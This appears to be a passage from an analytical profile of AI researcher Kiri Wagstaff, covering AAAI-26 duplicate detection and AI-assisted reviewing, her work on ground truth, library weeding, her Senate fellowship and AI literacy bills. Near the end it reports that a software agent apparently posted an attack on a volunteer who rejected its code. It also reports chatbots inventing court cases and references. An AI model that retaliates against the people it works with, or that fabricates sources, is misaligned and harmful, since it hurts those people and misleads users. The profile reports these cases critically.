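Somebody has very likely met the fifth challenge, since it requires saving only one life and medicine now uses machine learning much more. The second has probably been met too. Proving either requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Whether the first has been met depends on what counts as relying on an analysis, and the fourth doesn't specify whose break-ins should fall by half. The third and sixth may be impossible to prove, because nobody can observe a war that good translation prevented, or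 easily separate one system's effect on a whole country from everything else.

### Editing, and recognition

Wagstaff next tried to give applied work a place to be published. She and Cynthia Rudin edited a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, published in April 2014 according to dblp's *Machine Learning, Volume 95* (2014). In their guidelines for reviewers in *Machine Learning for Science and Society*, they asked for "actual, measurable impact" and ruled out algorithm comparisons that barely discussed what the results meant.

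The editors accepted seven of 27 submissions. Some authors sent benchmark results with no input from subject experts, and some didn't seem to know how to write a paper about impact. One accepted paper described software that flagged suspicious access to patients' records. The hospital investigated based on its predictions and sanctioned offenders. In response to Braun's point about applied journals, the editors said that no applied journal was an obvious fit for Rudin's work using machine learning to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York.

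In 2023 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected Wagstaff a Fellow. AAAI cited her "significant contributions to deployed AI systems in NASA ground and spacecraft operations" and her contributions to AI education and clustering algorithms.

By 2025 ICML was holding sessions for position papers, and Wagstaff moderated one called "Better Ways to Do Machine Learning" (ICML, *Oral 1B Positions*). One of the papers, by Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee, warned that peer review was in crisis because major AI conferences now received more than 10,000 submissions each. AAAI (2025) lists Wagstaff as one of five associate program chairs for AAAI-26, its January 2026 conference, where submissions roughly doubled to around 30,000.

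### Catching duplicate papers

AAAI does not allow authors to have the same paper under review at another conference or journal. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, a report by Wagstaff, Biswas and five colleagues (2026), describes how the organizers looked for violations. Exact copies were easy to find, but "obfuscated duplicates" were harder because they present the same work in different words, sometimes with identical results for algorithms with different names. In "alternative universe" pairs, the same authors submit two slightly different solutions to one problem without comparing them, and each paper may claim that its solution is the best.

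The check had three steps:

1. Staff at OpenReview, the platform that handles submissions, scored the similarity of titles and abstracts from 0 to 1. They looked for pairs with at least one author in common, both within AAAI-26 and between it and nine other venues. About 17,500 such pairs scored 0.9 or more.
2. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, compared the full text of many of these pairs, without the authors' names. It rated the overlap from 0 to 5 and gave a reason. Ninety pairs with a shared author got a 5.
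3. Three people read the worst pairs independently. The organizers rejected a paper only if all three agreed that it broke the rules.

They rejected 141 papers in all. At least 46 were exact copies of papers at NeurIPS, another large conference, so three people didn't need to read them in full.

The organizers were wise to use GPT-5 only to set priorities. Among the pairs it had rated 5, the human readers confirmed 39 of 49 that involved other venues but only 12 of the 21 they checked within AAAI. It also missed some, since the organizers rejected papers from pairs it had rated as low as 2. The instructions may partly explain these errors. They reserved a 5 for "clear plagiarism, with verbatim reuse", which poorly describes a carefully reworded paper. GPT-5 also had to judge whether the papers were "malicious attempts" to get around the policy, and it can't always determine motive from the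 text alone.

Wagstaff and her co-authors believe the true number of violations is probably in the thousands. That is possible, but their evidence is mostly that co-authored papers had unusually similar abstracts. Co-authors often study related problems and write in a similar style, and abstract similarity correlated only moderately (about 0.5) with GPT-5's ratings. Wagstaff and her colleagues also suspect that generative AI is driving the growth, because it can reword a paper in seconds. This is plausible, but they give no comparable count from earlier years.

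Their most useful recommendation is to have the tools ready before submissions close. By the time they were ready to send warnings at AAAI-26, 318 of 545 suspect papers had already used up reviewers' time and then dropped out or failed ordinary review. They also want a single trained reader to replace the three, and a public contest in which some teams use AI to disguise published papers and others try to detect the disguised papers.

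### Reviews written by AI

The same conference tried using AI to review papers. Wagstaff and 12 co-authors describe the trial in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). They report that all 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labeled AI review, in addition to at least two from people. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer.

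The system read each paper five times, looking at its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work, and it then criticized and revised its own draft. The whole job took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered as a sponsor.

Authors, reviewers and senior members of the program committee returned 5,834 survey responses. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' largest lead was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for spotting technical errors. But respondents also found that AI reviews made too much of minor issues, contained more technical errors of their own, and made slightly more unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, people complained that the reviews were too long and sometimes misread the paper. About half of the reviewers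 and committee members who responded said the AI had overlooked something a person would probably have caught.

Even with this many responses, the comparison is imperfect because people chose whether to respond. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they may resent a human reviewer who gave them a low score. The preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among the other respondents.

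In a separate test that didn't rely on anyone's opinion of the reviews, the system caught 64% of 783 errors planted in copies of published papers, while a model given a single prompt caught 43%. However, language models both planted the errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them.

The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. These comments suggest that AI reviewers won't yet fix the problem Wagstaff raised in 2012, when she complained that human reviewers didn't ask whether an improvement made any difference outside the field.

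### Where the right answers come from

Wagstaff's latest criticism of the field concerns "ground truth", as researchers usually call the labels, or answers, that they train and test a system against. In *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, a paper for ICML 2026, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that people construct these labels through a series of choices, and that different choices would have produced different labels.

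For example, in one of Wagstaff's own Mars projects, the team counted a crater as fresh only if it had one image from before the impact and another from after it. The team therefore probably labeled some fresh craters "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed the spot in time. In another Mars project, a classifier for 14 types of terrain was 74% accurate. When the researchers merged the types into five, a new classifier reached 92%. Which classifier is better depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to know.

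Such choices can last for decades. In the 1990s, the makers of MNIST shrank its digits from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers were limited, and people who use classifiers trained on it still have to shrink new images to match. The creator of the mushroom data merged a third class, mushrooms of unknown edibility, into the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were. Nobody knows how many published results would change if the third class were restored.

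Högberg and colleagues want researchers to build more than one ground truth for a problem, compare the results, and document where each version is fit for use. They accept that this takes extra work. They argue that more data wouldn't remove the need for it, because someone still has to decide what to collect and how to label it.

Their title claims more than some of their examples support. Nothing about the Martian ground determines whether it has five types of terrain or 14. But a mushroom is either safe to eat or not, however it is labeled, and the problem with the data set is that it doesn't show where the experts were unsure. The practical advice depends only on the weaker claim that people's choices shape the labels, which is hard to dispute.

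How often the extra work would be worthwhile probably depends on the purpose. Högberg and colleagues cite the new ImageNet tests because accuracy changed with the way researchers selected the pictures, while defenders of benchmarks cite them because the models kept much the same ranking. One ground truth may therefore be enough for someone choosing between two models, but someone who needs to know how often a model will be wrong about mushrooms should have several.

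## What has she done in teaching, Congress and public education since leaving NASA?

Wagstaff was an associate research professor at Oregon State University while working at JPL, according to Amii's *AI Seminar* (2021), an event notice from a Canadian AI institute. She has also been a senior instructor at the university, and by July 2025 she was Special Advisor on Artificial Intelligence to its libraries.

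### Teaching what goes wrong

Her graduate course, "Machine Learning Challenges in the Real World", covers the work that she accused the field in 2012 of neglecting. Students who can already train a classifier learn what happens when they try to use one outside the laboratory. According to Wagstaff's *AI 539* syllabus (2023), half the grade comes from a project on a data set of the student's choice. Students must identify problems in the data, compare ways of dealing with them, and report the results in writing and to the class.

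The first classes are about data and its problems, such as missing values, one category that far outnumbers the others, or a sample that differs from the cases on which people will use the system. Students then turn to the classifier. Wagstaff's schedule, *How does machine learning perform in the wild?* (2023), lists one class called "Would you use your own classifier?" and another on which kinds of error matter most. Later classes cover data that changes over time, as it did when Curiosity drove into new terrain, and how to maintain a system, explain its predictions and defend it against attack. Oregon State University's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Expert in the U.S. Congress* says she would teach the course again in spring 2025.

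### Which books to discard

In the thesis for her library science degree, *Automated Classification to Improve the Efficiency of Weeding Library Collections* (Wagstaff, 2017), she studied "weeding", the librarians' term for removing worn, outdated or unused books. Weeding makes the remaining books easier to find, but it takes a lot of time. A weeding project that Wesleyan University started in 2011, with about 90,000 candidates for removal, took 17 librarians and more than 20 other people three years.

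Wagstaff had records for 80,346 of the candidates, including the library's final decision on each. The library had kept 60% and discarded 40%. She trained six classifiers on half of the books, using facts such as a book's age, its recent loans and how many other libraries had a copy, and tested them on the other half. All six matched the library's decisions about 72% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that kept everything. They identified between 87% and 99% of the discarded books, but the library had kept about two in five of the books they picked.

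It's also unclear how much time the method would save. The most informative data were the votes to keep a book, which librarians and faculty had cast during the project. Discarding every book without a faculty vote would have matched 68% of the decisions. Among books that nobody had voted to keep, one of the classifiers could barely predict which ones the library would discard. The predictions therefore depended heavily on the human review that Wagstaff wanted to shorten, and a library without such votes can expect less accurate ones.

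She also acknowledged that the data didn't record a book's physical condition or the quality of its content, and that, as far as she knew, nobody had measured how often two librarians would agree. She wanted librarians to use the predictions to decide what to review first and to make the final decision themselves, much as the AAAI-26 organizers later did with GPT-5.

Her present job at the libraries involves more teaching about AI than managing books. She has helped build the university's AI Literacy Center, a joint project of the libraries and the Center for Teaching and Learning. Laurie Bridges, a librarian and professor, directs the center, which offers workshops, videos and guides to students, faculty and staff. Wagstaff's library training probably helps, since librarians already teach people to judge where information comes from.

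### A year in the Senate

In August 2023 Wagstaff moved to Washington to join a "rapid response" group of AI specialists recruited by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places scientists in the federal government for a year at a time. She interviewed on August 15, got an offer three days later and flew out on August 30. Oregon State University reported that the AAAS had chosen six people for the group from 130 applicants. She joined the office of Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former astronaut.

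Wagstaff says she gave technical advice on AI bills, looked for ideas for new ones, trained Kelly's staff to use AI, and met with companies, federal agencies and constituents. She also worked on bills about NASA, aviation and commercial space. That autumn the Senate held nine private forums to educate itself about AI, each with at least 20 experts, compared with about three witnesses at a committee hearing.

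Her fellowship convinced her that Congress is "hungry for technical expertise". In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), a talk she gave at JPL, she said there had been 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. That is good evidence that offices want technical help, though it doesn't show how often they follow the advice.

Wagstaff also thinks one person can have a lot of influence. She urges researchers to take a one-page brief to their representatives and to answer the government's requests for public comment, some of which get few replies. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan but only 350 on its plan for AI research.

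### The Consumers LEARN AI Act

Wagstaff worked on a bill of her own to promote AI literacy, which she defines as knowing enough about AI to decide whether and how to use it. The idea came from a list she discussed with Kelly. One model was the federal government's work on financial literacy, which has had its own commission since 2003. She had written many research papers but never a law, and she also had to find a Republican to co-lead the bill. Some offices turned her down, some were busy with other AI topics, and one asked if she could make the bill cost nothing.

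Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill as S. 4838 on July 30, 2024. The *Consumers LEARN AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have given the Secretary of Commerce three jobs:

1. Write a national strategy within six months to help people understand what AI products can and can't do.
2. Prepare guidance on specific uses, in areas such as personal finance, health care recommendations and running a business.
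3. Run a public campaign on television, radio and the internet, update it every year, and hire an outside organization to evaluate it.

A companion bill, H.R. 9673, followed in the House in September. Neither passed before that Congress ended. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2024), a separate Senate bill from Todd Young and Brian Schatz, proposed a one-year AI literacy campaign. It got further than the other two when the Commerce Committee sent it to the full Senate in December. In May 2025 the four senators combined the two Senate bills as S. 1699, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025).

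| | Kelly and Rounds, 2024 | Merged bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Yes | No |
| Guidance on specific uses | Yes | Yes, within the campaign |
| Length of campaign | No end date | Ends five years after the bill becomes law |
| Money | "Such sums as may be necessary" for 2025–2034 | No additional funds |
| One measure of success | Whether people adopt AI products and like them | Whether people adopt best practices |
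| Says that developers remain responsible for safety | Yes | No |

The merged bill does less but has a better measure of success. The 2024 version would have counted increased use of AI products as a sign of the campaign's success, which fits poorly with Wagstaff's view that people who understand AI may reasonably decide not to use it. The new bill also adds material on scams, deepfakes and people's legal rights.

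The bill has since gained two more sponsors. In June 2026 the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed its referral to the Commerce Committee in May 2025 as the last action, and there has been no sign of progress since. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Wagstaff has stayed in policy work since her year in the Senate. Her page *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work* lists her as a member of AAAI's US Policy Committee and the American Library Association's AI Policy Working Group, but doesn't describe her contributions to either group's work.

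### Would teaching the public help?

Much of Wagstaff's evidence that people's ignorance of AI does harm comes from the courts, where lawyers have cited cases that chatbots invented. In her September 2025 talk *Elevating Artificial Intelligence Literacy for All*, she reported 327 legal decisions that mention such problems. In her April 2026 talk *What do we need to know about Artificial Intelligence?*, she reported 1,275.

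She calls this exponential growth, but the count comes from an online database and rose unevenly, by 13 between her talks of February 9 and March 5, 2026, and by 371 between the March and April talks. It probably depends on when people added cases as well as on when lawyers made mistakes. The problem is still clearly common and, as Wagstaff says, it also hurts the lawyers' clients.

She also cites a Rutgers University survey about AI in which fewer than 1% of 4,767 Americans got all eight items right. The result shows a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't show that a public campaign would improve it.

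The cases suggest that education would help with some mistakes more than others. In one case, lawyers checked the first few citations, found them accurate and assumed that the rest were too. A warning might have prevented that. In an Oregon case, a lawyer said that a paralegal had used Google for research and apparently found AI-written text, so the paralegal may not have known that AI was involved.

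Experts make these mistakes as well. In *Urgent Questions About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wagstaff and Bridges cite an analysis of 300 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran the analysis and confirmed invented references in 50 of the papers. The researchers who wrote those papers presumably knew how language models work.

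A more basic objection is that public education shifts the burden from the companies that sell AI to the people who use it. If a chatbot invents a court case, its maker can point to the campaign and say the user should have known better. Some supporters of the 2024 bill also stood to gain from wider use of AI. In a press release, Senator Mark Kelly's office quoted praise from IBM and from BSA, a software trade group, which said AI literacy helps "spur the adoption" of responsibly developed AI. But Consumer Action and AARP, which represents older Americans, also supported the bill.

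The bill addressed this by stating that education could "supplement, although not replace" developers' responsibility to make their products safe and to warn people about unsuitable uses. Wagstaff took the same position in *The State of AI and Questions We All Should Be Asking* (2025), where user education was one of three remedies, alongside government action and better decisions by developers. For example, she suggested that a chatbot could tell users which requests it handles well, which answers they should check and when they should ask an expert.

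That meets the objection in principle, but the bill did little to put it into practice. The sentence about developers was in the findings, so it placed no duty on any company, and the 2025 version omits it.

### A discount for your driving data

In her talks, Wagstaff repeatedly uses the example of some car insurers' offer of a discount to drivers who let the company track how they drive. She asks her audience if they would sign up, and tells them there is "no one right answer". She wants them to ask what data the company will collect and how it will use that data, and then decide if the discount is worth it.

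When the journalist Nicola Jones interviewed Wagstaff for *Nature* in 2024, Wagstaff didn't want an AI service to transcribe the conversation, because the company might use it to train its AI. In a blog post titled *The US Congress is taking on AI*, Jones (2024) recalls adding a line to her own email signature afterwards to tell people which services she uses.

The insurance example is fairly easy because the driver who gives up the data also gets the discount. Wagstaff also raises harder cases, such as doorbell cameras and voice assistants that can record visitors who never agreed to it. She asks owners if they tell their guests. People in the street have even less choice about facial recognition cameras. Informed consumers can't solve these problems by themselves, and Wagstaff points out that the United States has no federal data privacy law. Oregon has had its own since July 2024. It lets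 people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, and opt out of its sale.

### Safety and regulation

Wagstaff seems to favor more regulation of AI, though she hasn't set out a detailed plan. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Issues* (2026), a guest lecture at Oregon State, she showed pictures of robots in public places and said anyone could release one with whatever behavior they liked. She called this "one argument for AI regulation". In her JPL talk a month earlier, she said there was "almost no federal AI regulation (so far)".

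She often tells audiences about existing laws. A 2025 federal law bans posting intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them on request. A 2026 Oregon law requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI and to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue for $1,000 per violation. She also warns that a December 2025 presidential order is intended to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy.

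Most of her safety examples involve products that people already use. In the same lecture she showed that passwords from chatbots look random but follow predictable patterns, which makes them weak. She also described a software agent that submitted code to a project in February 2026. After a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, a post attacking him appeared on the agent's blog. An anonymous person who claimed to be the agent's operator later apologized. Wagstaff noted that nobody knew whether the agent had acted by itself, a person had prompted it, or a person had only pretended to be an agent. The difference matters for liability, because the law treats AI as property and someone has to be responsible for what it does.

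She has published little about the risks of much more advanced AI, such as systems that people can no longer control. Her stated aim in public talks is to "walk the line between hype and doomsday". She lists California's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, but doesn't say what she thinks of it.

Some of her public statements about AI's limits now look too strong. In two talks in 2025 she said that generative AI "does not reason, analyze, deduce (or think)". People disagree about what counts as reasoning, but models now solve long problems in mathematics and programming, and an audience that took her literally could underestimate them. In her April 2026 talk she made a more defensible claim, that a language model is a "model of language, not reality".

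Her practical advice has held up better. She tells people to try a task themselves before asking AI, because the first answer they see tends to anchor their thinking. She also tells them to use AI where they can easily check the result.
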